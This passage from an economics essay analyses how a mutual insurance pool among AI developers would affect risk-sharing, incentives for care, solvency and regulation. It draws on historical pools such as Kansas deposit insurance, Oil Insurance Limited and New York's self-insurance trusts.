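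The premium hardly depended on risk. A bank with $100,000 of insured deposits and $10,000 of capital paid $45 a year, and it saved $2.50 if it raised its capital by half.

*Which Banks Choose Deposit Insurance?* (Wheelock and Kumbhakar, 1995) found that risk-prone banks were the most likely to join at the start, despite the entry rules. It also found both adverse selection and moral hazard over the fund's first ten years. In August 1910, capital averaged 18.8 percent of assets at the insured banks in Wheelock and Wilson's sample and 23.8 percent at the uninsured ones. The fund had been open for only about a year, so much of this difference probably reflects which banks joined. Farm prices collapsed in 1920, and over the next six years insured banks failed at twice the rate of state banks that had stayed out.

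The fund kept its members while premiums were low. Membership peaked in 1923 at 681 banks, almost two-thirds of those eligible, which suggests that many reasonably sound banks must have thought the cover worth about $45. Losses then drove them away. The fund charged the maximum premium from 1924 and stopped paying claims in 1925. Several banks that had left refused to pay their share of the earlier losses, and in 1926 the state supreme court ruled that a bank could leave without further liability by giving up the bonds it had deposited as security. For the bank with $100,000 of deposits, those bonds were worth $500, a little over two years of premiums at the maximum rate. By 1927 fewer than 10 percent of eligible banks remained. Depositors of failed members never recovered 29 percent of their insured money.

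Kansas also had a stricter private insurer. Federal officials had ruled that federally chartered national banks could not join the state fund, so bankers founded the Bankers Deposit Guaranty and Surety Company. According to *Kansas’ Experiment with Private Deposit Insurance* (Davison and Ramirez, 2021), the company hired outside accountants to examine applicants. A bank or one of its shareholders had to buy stock in the insurer worth 2.5 percent of the bank's capital and surplus. Its rates were more predictable than those of the state fund, which could raise its charges fivefold.

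At the company's peak, about half of the national banks in Kansas were members, which suggests that a pool with strict entry rules can still attract many members. Membership was not associated with a higher risk of failure, although smaller members held 12 to 18 percent less capital relative to their assets. The company stopped guaranteeing deposits in 1922, before the worst of the farm crisis, so nobody knows how its members would have fared if it had continued. Davison and Ramirez also found that banks were more likely to join if neighboring banks belonged to the state fund. A careful AI developer might similarly buy cover to avoid losing business customers to an insured rival, a benefit that the five-developer example leaves out.

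### Oil companies and hurricanes

Oil Insurance Limited, a mutual in Bermuda, began in 1971 because petrochemical companies could not buy enough commercial insurance, according to i-law, a legal information service. It pays for damage to its members' property and for pollution. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that it insured 83 energy companies and had lost $548 million in 2004, when Hurricane Ivan crossed the Gulf of Mexico.

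The hurricanes of 2005 cost OIL $2.8 billion. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported that it then halved its aggregate limit, the most it would pay all members together for a single event, to $500 million. Members disagreed over who should pay for storms. At a special meeting in October 2006, they considered charging more of the premium to companies with property exposed to hurricanes, according to Business Insurance's *OIL may increase limits for some risks* (2006). Insurance Post's *OIL to lose 9 members at 1/1* reported the departure of nine members, with about 12 percent of the insured assets, on 1 January 2007. That June, OIL created separate premium classes for onshore and offshore Atlantic storm risks and raised the storm limit to $750 million.

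It is not clear how many of the nine left because they were paying for other companies' storm losses. Electric utilities had more reason than most to object because, as i-law pointed out, few of them had gained from the jump in energy prices that helped most other members after the 2005 hurricanes. Yet some stayed. Oil Insurance Limited's *The OIL Group of Companies* (2012) listed Électricité de France and DTE Energy among the mutual's 52 members. Membership had fallen from 83 in seven years, which suggests that the mutual became less attractive, though mergers may account for part of the decline.

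Oil Insurance Limited could see which members had platforms in the Gulf. An AI pool could similarly create a separate class for models designed for biological research, for example, so that developers that sell none would not pay for losses from them. Members would find it harder to agree on classes based on how careful each developer is.

But the members would not need to know the chance of an accident. Wu describes two farmers who agree to split their crop losses because they think their risks are equal, though neither knows how large those risks are. If a third farmer plants twice as much, the others need to know only that his risk is double theirs. In the AI example, if developers agreed that the risky members were three times as dangerous as the safe ones, they could set each risky member's share at one-third and each safe member's at one-ninth. A $60 billion accident would then cost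 each risky member $20 billion and each safe member about $6.7 billion. On average, a safe member would pay $0.6 billion a year, the same as an accurate premium. Developers may struggle to agree on who is risky, though, because each may believe it is one of the safe ones.

### Charges for leaving

According to Miller's *OIL strikes it rich*, low claims and penalty premiums from departing members helped Oil Insurance Limited earn income for a second year after 2005. Such charges stop departing members from passing their share of past losses to those who remain.

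An AI pool would need such an exit charge because it would probably collect for a very large accident over several years. Suppose each of five members owed $12 billion, payable in five yearly installments of $2.4 billion. If a member could leave by giving up a $1 billion deposit, it would do so immediately. The exit charge therefore has to equal everything the member still owes, and after the Kansas ruling a pool would be wise to hold enough security to cover it. Since some harm is discovered late, a former member should also keep paying its share for accidents that began while it was a member.

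A high exit charge makes developers more reluctant to join, because a careful developer can't be sure its partners will still be careful in three years, after several new models and perhaps a change of management. Good inspections could encourage departures, because members may decide to leave when a report shows that another member has become dangerous. Requiring a year's notice would give the pool time to correct the problem or find new members, without trapping anyone for long.

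### What members declare in a fire mutual

Developers of unequal size could each choose an amount of cover and contribute in proportion to it, instead of buying identical policies. Farmers in Canillo, a parish in Andorra, have insured their buildings this way since 1882. *La Crema* (Cabrales, Calvó-Armengol and Jackson, 2003) studies their mutual. Once a year, each farmer declares a value for every building he owns. If his barn burns down, he receives the declared value, and all the members, including him, contribute in proportion to their own declarations. A higher declaration increases both his payout and his share of the bill for other members' fires, so the mutual does not need to appraise the barn.

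In a large group, each farmer does best by declaring close to the true value of his property. Cabrales and colleagues calculated what a farmer with property worth 10,000 should declare if half the members owned that much and the other half owned 30,000. He should declare 9,925 in a group of a hundred, about 8,000 in a group of four, and only 6,000 in a group of two. Even in the group of four, his gain from under-declaring is less than 2 percent of his gain from being insured. The rule fails with two very unequal members, because the richer one declares as much as the rules allow. Five developers could probably use a similar rule to decide how much cover each one wanted.

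The scheme would not deal with differences in how likely members are to need cover. The calculations assume that every farm is equally likely to burn. In the AI example, an extra $1 billion of cover would cost a member roughly $18 million a year. If the cover replaced money the member would otherwise pay itself, it would be worth $30 million a year to a risky developer but only $10 million to a safe one, so risky developers would declare as much as they could and safe ones as little as they could.

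The Andorrans handled this problem with entry and conduct rules. According to a 1904 account, village mutuals could refuse buildings with an above-average risk of fire. La Crema's commissioners reported careless maintenance, and the mutual would not pay a member known to carry wooden torches. In 1928 it added standards for electric wiring. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that farms with very different risks could form separate pools. A hundred farms could split up without losing much of the benefit of pooling, but five developers would end up in groups of three and two.

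### When cautious firms buy more insurance

The companies that most want insurance are not always the ones most likely to have an accident. A cautious homeowner, for example, may both lock the doors and insure the furniture. In 2006, the economists Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found evidence of this pattern in American long-term care insurance. People who expected to need a nursing home were more likely to buy it. So were cautious people, who wore seat belts and used preventive health care, but they were less likely to need a nursing home. The two effects roughly canceled out, so buyers as a group entered nursing homes no more often than other people. In 2000, Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié likewise found that young French drivers with fuller insurance did not have more accidents than those with the legal minimum.

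The leaders of a careful developer may dislike risk in the same way, or want victims to receive full compensation. In the example, they would have to value avoiding risk and compensating victims at $680 million a year to accept the flat premium, but at only $200 million to accept a premium based on their own risk. A pool that bases premiums on each member's risk is therefore much more likely to attract them.

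A safe developer may also join a pool to gain influence over its risky rivals. Suppose an accident at any company would cost each of the others $5 billion in lost business and new restrictions. If the pool's inspectors reduced both risky developers' yearly chance of an accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, each safe developer would save $200 million a year on average, just enough to justify the accurate premium. But it would save the same amount without joining, as long as the risky developers joined and accepted inspection.

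The Kansas banks are a better guide to developers than French drivers or Americans planning for old age, because the banks were businesses deciding whether to share losses with competitors. The state banks in Kansas that stayed out of federal deposit insurance in the 1930s were also generally stronger than those that joined. However, deposit insurance helped weak banks attract deposits, and an AI pool would give a reckless developer no comparable advantage. The tendency for the riskiest to join might therefore be weaker among developers than it was among banks.

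### Rich developers, poor developers and captives

The benefit of joining also depends on how much a developer has to lose. A safe developer with only $5 billion expects to lose $50 million a year outside the pool, so a fair premium of $600 million costs it twelve times as much. A safe developer that can pay the full $60 billion expects to lose $600 million, the same as the fair premium. If the pool charges everyone $1.08 billion, a developer gains on average only if it has a 3 percent chance of an accident and more than $36 billion to lose, so rich, dangerous developers would be the most eager to join.

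The richest developers can also use a pure captive. Naik (2026) reported in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* that the insurance broker Marsh expects captives to take on much of the risk of AI data centers. More than 6,000 captives now operate worldwide and collect about $240 billion a year in premiums, almost a fifth more than two years earlier. AM Best, a credit-rating firm, says that the roughly 150 American captives it rates saved more than $8 billion over five years.

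Marsh advises companies on captives, so it has an interest in their growth. That growth is mainly in cover for property damage, though Marsh expects some liability cover to follow. But captives would have a similar attraction for catastrophe cover. A safe developer that insured itself through a captive would keep any surplus from years with few claims, while in a mutual it would share that surplus with riskier companies. If the richest safe developers chose captives, the pool would lose its safest members and much of the money it could draw on after an accident.

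A law could bar pure captives, as Trout's proposed mandate would. A less drastic option is to let a member's captive pay the member's retention, while the pool pays only the part of a loss above that amount. The developer would then keep most of the benefit of its own good record and still share the largest losses.

### Entry rules and new competitors

Strict entry rules would protect the safe members but exclude the developers most likely to cause accidents. If the pool in the example admitted only the three safe developers, the two responsible for two-thirds of the expected accidents would keep operating without its inspections. The pool could instead admit those two on probation, with frequent inspections and a $1.8 billion premium, but they would have no financial reason to accept unless customers, investors or the law required membership.

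Entry rules could also keep out new competitors, which would benefit the companies that own the pool. A start-up has no safety record and may struggle to buy a share of the insurer, which the private insurer in Kansas required of its members. Even a fair premium of $600 million a year could be too much for a start-up with $5 billion in assets, since it would take 12 percent of them. That premium may still be fair, because the start-up's accident would do as much harm as any other developer's.

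A rule is harder to defend when it is based on a company's age or size instead of the danger its models pose. The Kansas fund waived its one-year rule for applicants in towns with no other member, so that new banks could serve places without an insured bank. An AI pool could first assess what a developer's models can do. If a newcomer's weaker models had only a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing the accident, its fair premium would be $60 million. The pool could also publish its standards and let people from outside the industry decide on applications. Both measures would make it harder for established developers to present a commercial objection as a safety concern.

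### Compulsory membership

Requiring developers to belong would stop the pool from unraveling, but who paid would still depend on how premiums were set. In the example, victims go uncompensated for an average of $1.8 billion of damage a year without a pool. Compulsory membership at a flat premium would cover this. The three safe developers would together pay $2.04 billion a year more than they expect to lose on their own, while the two risky ones would together pay $240 million less. The safe developers would therefore fund all the victims' extra compensation and a discount for the risky ones, much as the conservative bankers in Kansas had feared.

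If membership were mandatory and premiums were accurate, each safe developer would pay $200 million a year more than it would expect to lose outside the pool, and each risky one would pay $600 million more. Every developer would then pay for the damage it was likely to cause. Accurate pricing matters more under a mandate because developers cannot leave the pool over a bad price. They could still move work to a country without the requirement, especially if the premium were high.

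Compulsory membership also makes expulsion much more serious. If the law prohibits uninsured developers from operating, competitors could close a company by voting to expel it. Members might hesitate to expel even a dangerous developer, and some might be tempted to expel a successful one. A regulator would have to review these decisions or arrange other insurance for the expelled developer while it corrected the problem.

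## Whether a pool could pay for a catastrophe, and how its limit changes incentives

Even if every developer had to join, a pool of five companies might still be unable to pay for the accidents it is meant to cover. An insurer of a million homes pays about the same amount for fires each year, but a pool of five developers would have no large losses in most years and then one that exceeded all the premiums it had ever collected.

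In the example of the $60 billion accident, suppose each developer's yearly chance of an accident stays at 1.25 percent, as it is without a pool. The five developers' expected damage is then $3.75 billion a year in total, and a pool that collected that much would need 16 years to save $60 billion. But there is a 28 percent chance of an accident in the first five years, when the pool would have less than $19 billion and its members would have to cover the rest themselves. An investor-owned insurer can spread such a loss over investors across the capital markets, as Barigozzi and colleagues point out, while a mutual can spread it only over its members.

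### Losses with a common cause

The example also assumes that at most one accident happens in a year. Trout and colleagues list several ways many AI companies could suffer losses together. Attackers could plant harmful data that ends up in every developer's training runs, or find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) that works on every model. They could also exploit a flaw in a protocol that nearly all agents use. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss. Developers also replace so much of their software every few months that a hidden flaw may not last long. A single appeal ruling that expanded liability for AI would also increase what every member of a pool owed. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

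Pooling cannot spread a loss that hits everybody. Suppose all five developers copy the same training technique, and a flaw in it later costs each of them $30 billion in damages. Each pays $30 billion whether or not they split the total equally.

However, the pool reduces the reward for choosing a different technique from other members. Without a pool, a developer that had done so would owe nothing and save the full $30 billion. In the pool, it would pay a fifth of its rivals' $120 billion, or $24 billion, and save only $6 billion. Members would therefore have less reason to avoid a technique that everyone else was using, and would be more likely to fail together. The pool could charge more for shared techniques, but it would need to know how each member trains its models, which is what members most want to keep secret.

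The members' assets could also shrink together. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched. They warn that a catastrophic AI failure could make the market fall sharply. If an accident halved what each developer could pay, the five could raise $100 billion instead of $200 billion just as the claims arrived. A retrospective premium is therefore hardest to collect after the kind of accident it is meant for. Money the pool had collected in advance and invested outside the AI industry would be safer.

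### Stakes up to the pool's limit and beyond

How much a pool weakens care depends on the size of the accident. Without a pool, a developer that causes an accident costing L billion dollars has a stake of L billion or $40 billion, whichever is smaller. Under the equal split, its stake is L/5 billion or $40 billion, whichever is smaller. The table treats each size of accident separately and uses the same relationship between safety spending and risk as before.

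| Cost of the accident | Stake without a pool | Stake under the equal split | Yearly chance per developer without a pool | Yearly chance under the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $20bn | $4bn | 2.5% | 5% |
| $40bn | $40bn | $8bn | 1.25% | 5% |
| $60bn | $40bn | $12bn | 1.25% | 4.2% |
| $100bn | $40bn | $20bn | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| $200bn | $40bn | $40bn | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| $1,000bn | $40bn | $40bn | 1.25% | 1.25% |

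Pooling cuts the developer's stake by four-fifths for any accident that costs up to $40 billion. The cut shrinks for larger accidents and disappears at $200 billion, the most the five companies can pay together. The equal split therefore weakens care most when the developer could have paid for the accident alone, and in those cases victims gain nothing from the pool. At $200 billion, the split does not weaken care, and victims receive five times as much as they would without the pool.

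A $1,000 billion accident is too large for any of these arrangements. It would justify each developer spending $2.3 billion a year on safety, which would reduce its chance of causing the accident to 0.05 percent. A developer with $40 billion at stake spends $0.69 billion and is 25 times as likely to cause it. Dividing the loss differently among the five developers cannot close this gap, because together they can pay only a fifth of the loss. Even if the pool could observe care and charged an accurate premium for $200 billion of cover, each developer's chance would fall only to 0.25 percent, five times the 0.05 percent that the full loss would justify.

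In practice, five companies would hardly agree that one member's accident could bankrupt them all, so the pool would limit its cover. Suppose the members split the first M billion dollars equally and the developer at fault pays the rest until its money runs out. The pool then stops weakening that developer's stake once the accident costs, in billions of dollars,

40 + 0.8M.

The same figure is the most that victims can collect. It is $80 billion with a $50 billion limit, and $200 billion if the only limit is the members' full assets. Each further $10 billion of cover lets victims collect up to $8 billion more, but also adds $8 billion to the range of accidents for which the pool weakens care. Residual liability avoids this trade-off because rivals pay last.

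### New York's workers' compensation trusts

Many of New York State's group self-insurance trusts, a type of member-owned pool, defaulted in 2007 and 2008. In the early 2000s, about 10,000 employers had used these trusts to insure against their workers' injuries (Insurance Journal, 2013). Each trust covered firms in one industry. Members shared any surplus, but each was liable for the entire deficit if the others did not pay (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). Courthouse News' *Giant Self-Insurance Fiasco in New York* adds that similar businesses could keep their rates low by watching one another's safety practices.

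Brokers interviewed for *Companies Ignored N.Y. Brokers' Group Self-Insurance Trusts Risk Warnings* (Golden, 2012) said that the trusts charged 5 to 10 percent less than rival group insurance and assumed they would pay very little in claims. The brokers were not neutral, because they had lost clients to the trusts, but the trusts' deficits support their account. An injured worker may need payments for many years, so a trust that charges too little can appear solvent for a long time. One broker recalled that "no one cared" when state audits regularly showed several trusts to be short of money.

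Even after the trusts had failed, the state struggled to work out how much they owed. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that a task force put the combined deficit of 15 trusts at $498 million. A year later the estimate was $924.7 million for 17 trusts, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Liabilities From Insolvent New York Workers’ Comp Trusts Near $1 Billion* (2011). By late 2013 it was a little under $800 million for 23 trusts, after lawmakers forgave some fees and the state closed about half of the claims.

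About three-quarters of the first estimate came from trusts run by one company, Compensation Risk Managers. It gave up its license in 2008 to settle charges that included setting inadequate reserves and submitting false information, reportedly without admitting wrongdoing (PropertyCasualty360 (2008)). A trade association for self-insurers blamed the negligent operation of some trusts, and thought the task force had overreacted by recommending an end to the whole program (PropertyCasualty360 (2010)). But the members had hired this administrator, and their companies were at risk if it failed. Unlimited liability had made Indiana's bankers supervise one another closely, but it did not have that effect in trusts with up to several thousand small members. These members left the work to an outsider, and many did not understand what they had signed.

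The state then billed the members. It calculated that one carpentry company owed $336,000 for its share of a deficit in a trust with 2,676 members. Many members refused to pay. By February 2012, only 17 percent of the failed trusts' members had signed payment agreements, and the state had won court judgments for $3.9 million, less than half of 1 percent of the total. The following year, the state was suing about 2,500 businesses and offering others ten years to pay.

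Trusts that were still solvent had to contribute too. A lawyer for one group of them told PropertyCasualty360 (2008) that the group's yearly assessment had jumped from about $140,000 to $12 million. A court upheld the state's power to charge them but asked for more information about how the state had set the charges (Insurance Journal (2008)). Later, a state authority issued $369.7 million of bonds, which it would repay from charges on employers (DASNY's *Employer Assessment Revenue Bonds, Series 2013A (Federally Taxable)* (2013)). Nearly all of the state's employers pay those charges, including those that never joined a trust (Claims Journal (2013)). The state closed the program to new groups, and by April 2014 only three trusts remained, according to Big I New York, an association of insurance agents.

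None of these reports shows whether members' workplaces became more dangerous, so the trusts are evidence about solvency, not about how careful members were. Five AI developers would also understand their contract better than a carpentry company did. But they would have the same reason to vote for low premiums, and it would take even longer to find out that the premiums were too low. They would also have better lawyers to help them resist paying for a rival's accident. An AI pool would be wise to hold cash or security for most of what it promises and rely on retrospective premiums only for the rest.

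### Which layer the members pay for

A pool can add outside money in several ways, and the order in which the sources pay affects how careful developers are. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. Stetler bases the proposal on insurance for nuclear power, terrorism, crops, floods, and medical malpractice.

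This arrangement suits the pool's finances. Five companies can afford recurring losses, and after enough of these losses the pool can learn which members are careless. But an equal split weakens members' efforts to prevent these losses more than any others. Stetler's pool would therefore need large retentions and premiums that rose sharply after a loss.

Trout and colleagues sketch a coverage tower for AI catastrophes, layered like American nuclear insurance with the government at the top, but do not say how large each layer should be. The developers' mutual would work with commercial insurers and draw on their expertise, though Trout and colleagues do not expect those insurers to supply most of the money. As with the exhaustion threshold, a members' layer that started at $40 billion in the example would not reduce what the developer at fault stands to lose. Starting that layer higher would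 therefore do more for safety than adding another layer at the top.

### Catastrophe bonds

Outside investors could also take on some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets and use it to pay for a specified disaster if one occurred. Each developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon.

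Because the bonds' cash is already there, a fall in AI shares cannot wipe it out, as it could a rival developer's promise to pay. But the bonds would be expensive. AI Frontiers guesses that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent a year and would demand a coupon of 10 to 14 percent, because they cannot measure the risk well. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, less than 1 percent of the $60 billion accident. AI Frontiers thinks the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same prices, $100 billion of cover would cost each of the five developers $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, about as much as each should spend on safety to guard against a $1,000 billion accident.

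In the AI Frontiers proposal, the bonds are also meant to make developers safer, because each developer's coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices. At first this would have little effect. Doubling a careless developer's coupon would cost it $10 million a year, while the developers in the example already spend $690 million a year on safety without a pool. The index would also have to measure care, which insurers have found hard to do.

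A pool must also decide what triggers payment. If it waits for a court to award damages, payment will be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quick, but the payment may not match the harm. The pool could instead pay once AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total. Nobody would then have to prove whose model was at fault, but AI Frontiers concedes that this could weaken each developer's incentive to invest in safety, for the same reason an equal split does.

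Investors would also lose money on the bonds just as their AI shares fell, so they may want an even higher return. If the bonds did not sell at plausible prices, that would suggest, according to AI Frontiers, that the risk is greater than developers or regulators have assumed. But it could equally mean that investors do not understand the risk.

### Government backstops and expected rescue

Only a government could pay for most of a $1 trillion accident. Trout and colleagues argue that it should say in advance what it will cover, because insurers may otherwise withdraw after the first disaster and make the damage worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, so airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, and some flights and large construction projects stopped. In return for covering extreme losses, the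 government could require developers to improve their security, disclose more and pay a premium. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models.

A government backstop does not have to make developers less careful. If the government paid only for damage above $200 billion in the example, each developer would still lose its whole $40 billion and would be as careful as before. The danger is that insurers will ignore a risk that the government covers for free.

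American terrorism insurance offers some evidence of this. Under a 2002 law, the federal government reinsures terrorism losses up to an industry-wide total of $100 billion and charges insurers no premium in advance. In *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (2011), Michel-Kerjan and Raschky compared insurers' terrorism cover with their ordinary property cover, which has no such support. They found that insurers had spread their terrorism risks much less widely, which they called "tentative evidence for moral hazard". Michel-Kerjan and Pedell found that the average American company paid less than half what German companies paid for roughly comparable terrorism cover, and asked whether the American price was far too low.

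The two countries differ in other ways that could affect the price. The evidence concerns how carefully insurers chose and priced their risks, and neither finding shows that property owners took fewer precautions against an attack. That still matters for an AI pool, because the pool would use its choice and pricing of risks to make members careful. With free federal reinsurance, it would have less reason to turn away a dangerous developer or to worry that all its members used the same technique.

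Developers may also expect a government rescue that no law has promised. Trout and colleagues argue that a government cannot credibly refuse in advance to rescue a critical industry. A pool could make a rescue more likely. Without a pool, a $200 billion accident would bankrupt one developer, and its four competitors could take over its customers. Under the equal split, the accident would bankrupt all five, and a government whose economy depended on their models would find it very hard to let them close. If the developers expected an even chance of rescue, each would have $20 billion at stake in that accident instead of $40 billion, and would be twice as likely to cause it. This is another reason for a pool to cap what members owe for one another.

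The government could charge for its backstop. In a $1,000 billion accident, the backstop would cover the $800 billion that the five developers could not pay. At their present level of care, that cover would be worth $10 billion a year per developer. If the government and the pool could both observe care and set their charges accurately to reflect it, each developer would act as if the full $1,000 billion were at stake. It would spend the efficient $2.3 billion on safety, and the government's charge would fall to $0.4 billion. A flat charge of $10 billion would raise money but give developers no reason to be safer. The government would therefore need to measure care, and would face the same difficulty as a private insurer in doing so, though its classified tests might help.

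### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil has proposed making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. As Trout and colleagues summarize the idea, courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the harm actually done, against a developer that narrowly avoided a catastrophe. The award would reflect the expected loss from the developer's conduct.

For example, suppose a careless way of testing agents has a 20 percent chance each year of causing a minor break-in and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage from the disaster is $1 billion a year, but if it happened, the developer could pay for only a small part of the damage. If a court instead charged the developer $5 billion for each minor break-in, the developer would pay an average of $1 billion a year in punitive damages. It could afford each $5 billion charge, so it would have reason to change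 its testing.

A court would have to estimate how likely the disaster was from the same limited evidence that makes premiums hard to set. An estimate ten times too high would mean a $50 billion award, more than the developer has. The scheme also shares the weaknesses of premiums based on near misses, since developers could hide near misses, and the causes of near misses may differ from those of a disaster. Other scholars would limit or bar punitive damages because such damages make liability harder to insure. A pool would have to make the member at fault pay such awards alone. If the pool split them equally, the developer in the example would pay only $1 billion of each $5 billion award and would lose four-fifths of its incentive.

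If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to award, pay or receive damages. The threat of paying afterwards therefore cannot deter a developer from taking that risk, whatever the liability rule or the size of the pool. Weil's proposal partly addresses this problem because developers would pay before such a catastrophe. But it depends on a recognizable near miss coming first, and the damages could easily exceed what a developer can pay. If a court valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, damages for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion, twice what a developer in the example could pay.

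### What is left for regulation

For losses beyond what the industry can pay, the remaining option is to require precautions directly. A regulator can penalize a skipped test before anyone has been hurt, so the penalty can be small enough for the developer to pay. In the example, raising safety spending to the efficient level for a $1,000 billion accident would cost a developer about $1.1 billion a year, net of the fall in its own expected losses. If the regulator caught every violation, a yearly fine somewhat above that amount would be enough to make the developer comply. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about a thousandth of that. The power to stop a release would also work, and would not require the regulator to calculate the right fine.

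Regulators know less than developers do, and their rules can require useless precautions. They could begin with the precautions that, in Weil's view, guard against both ordinary and extreme losses. But rules are needed most for precautions that limit how far a disaster spreads. A pool whose members can pay at most $200 billion loses the same amount in a $1 trillion accident as in a $200 billion one, so it saves nothing by paying for a shutdown system that would reduce the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion.

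The pool's inspectors could still help a regulator, since they would already be inside the companies and know which rules were out of date. But the pool's approval should not count as proof that a developer has guarded against the worst accidents, because the pool loses no more money once the damage exceeds its limit.
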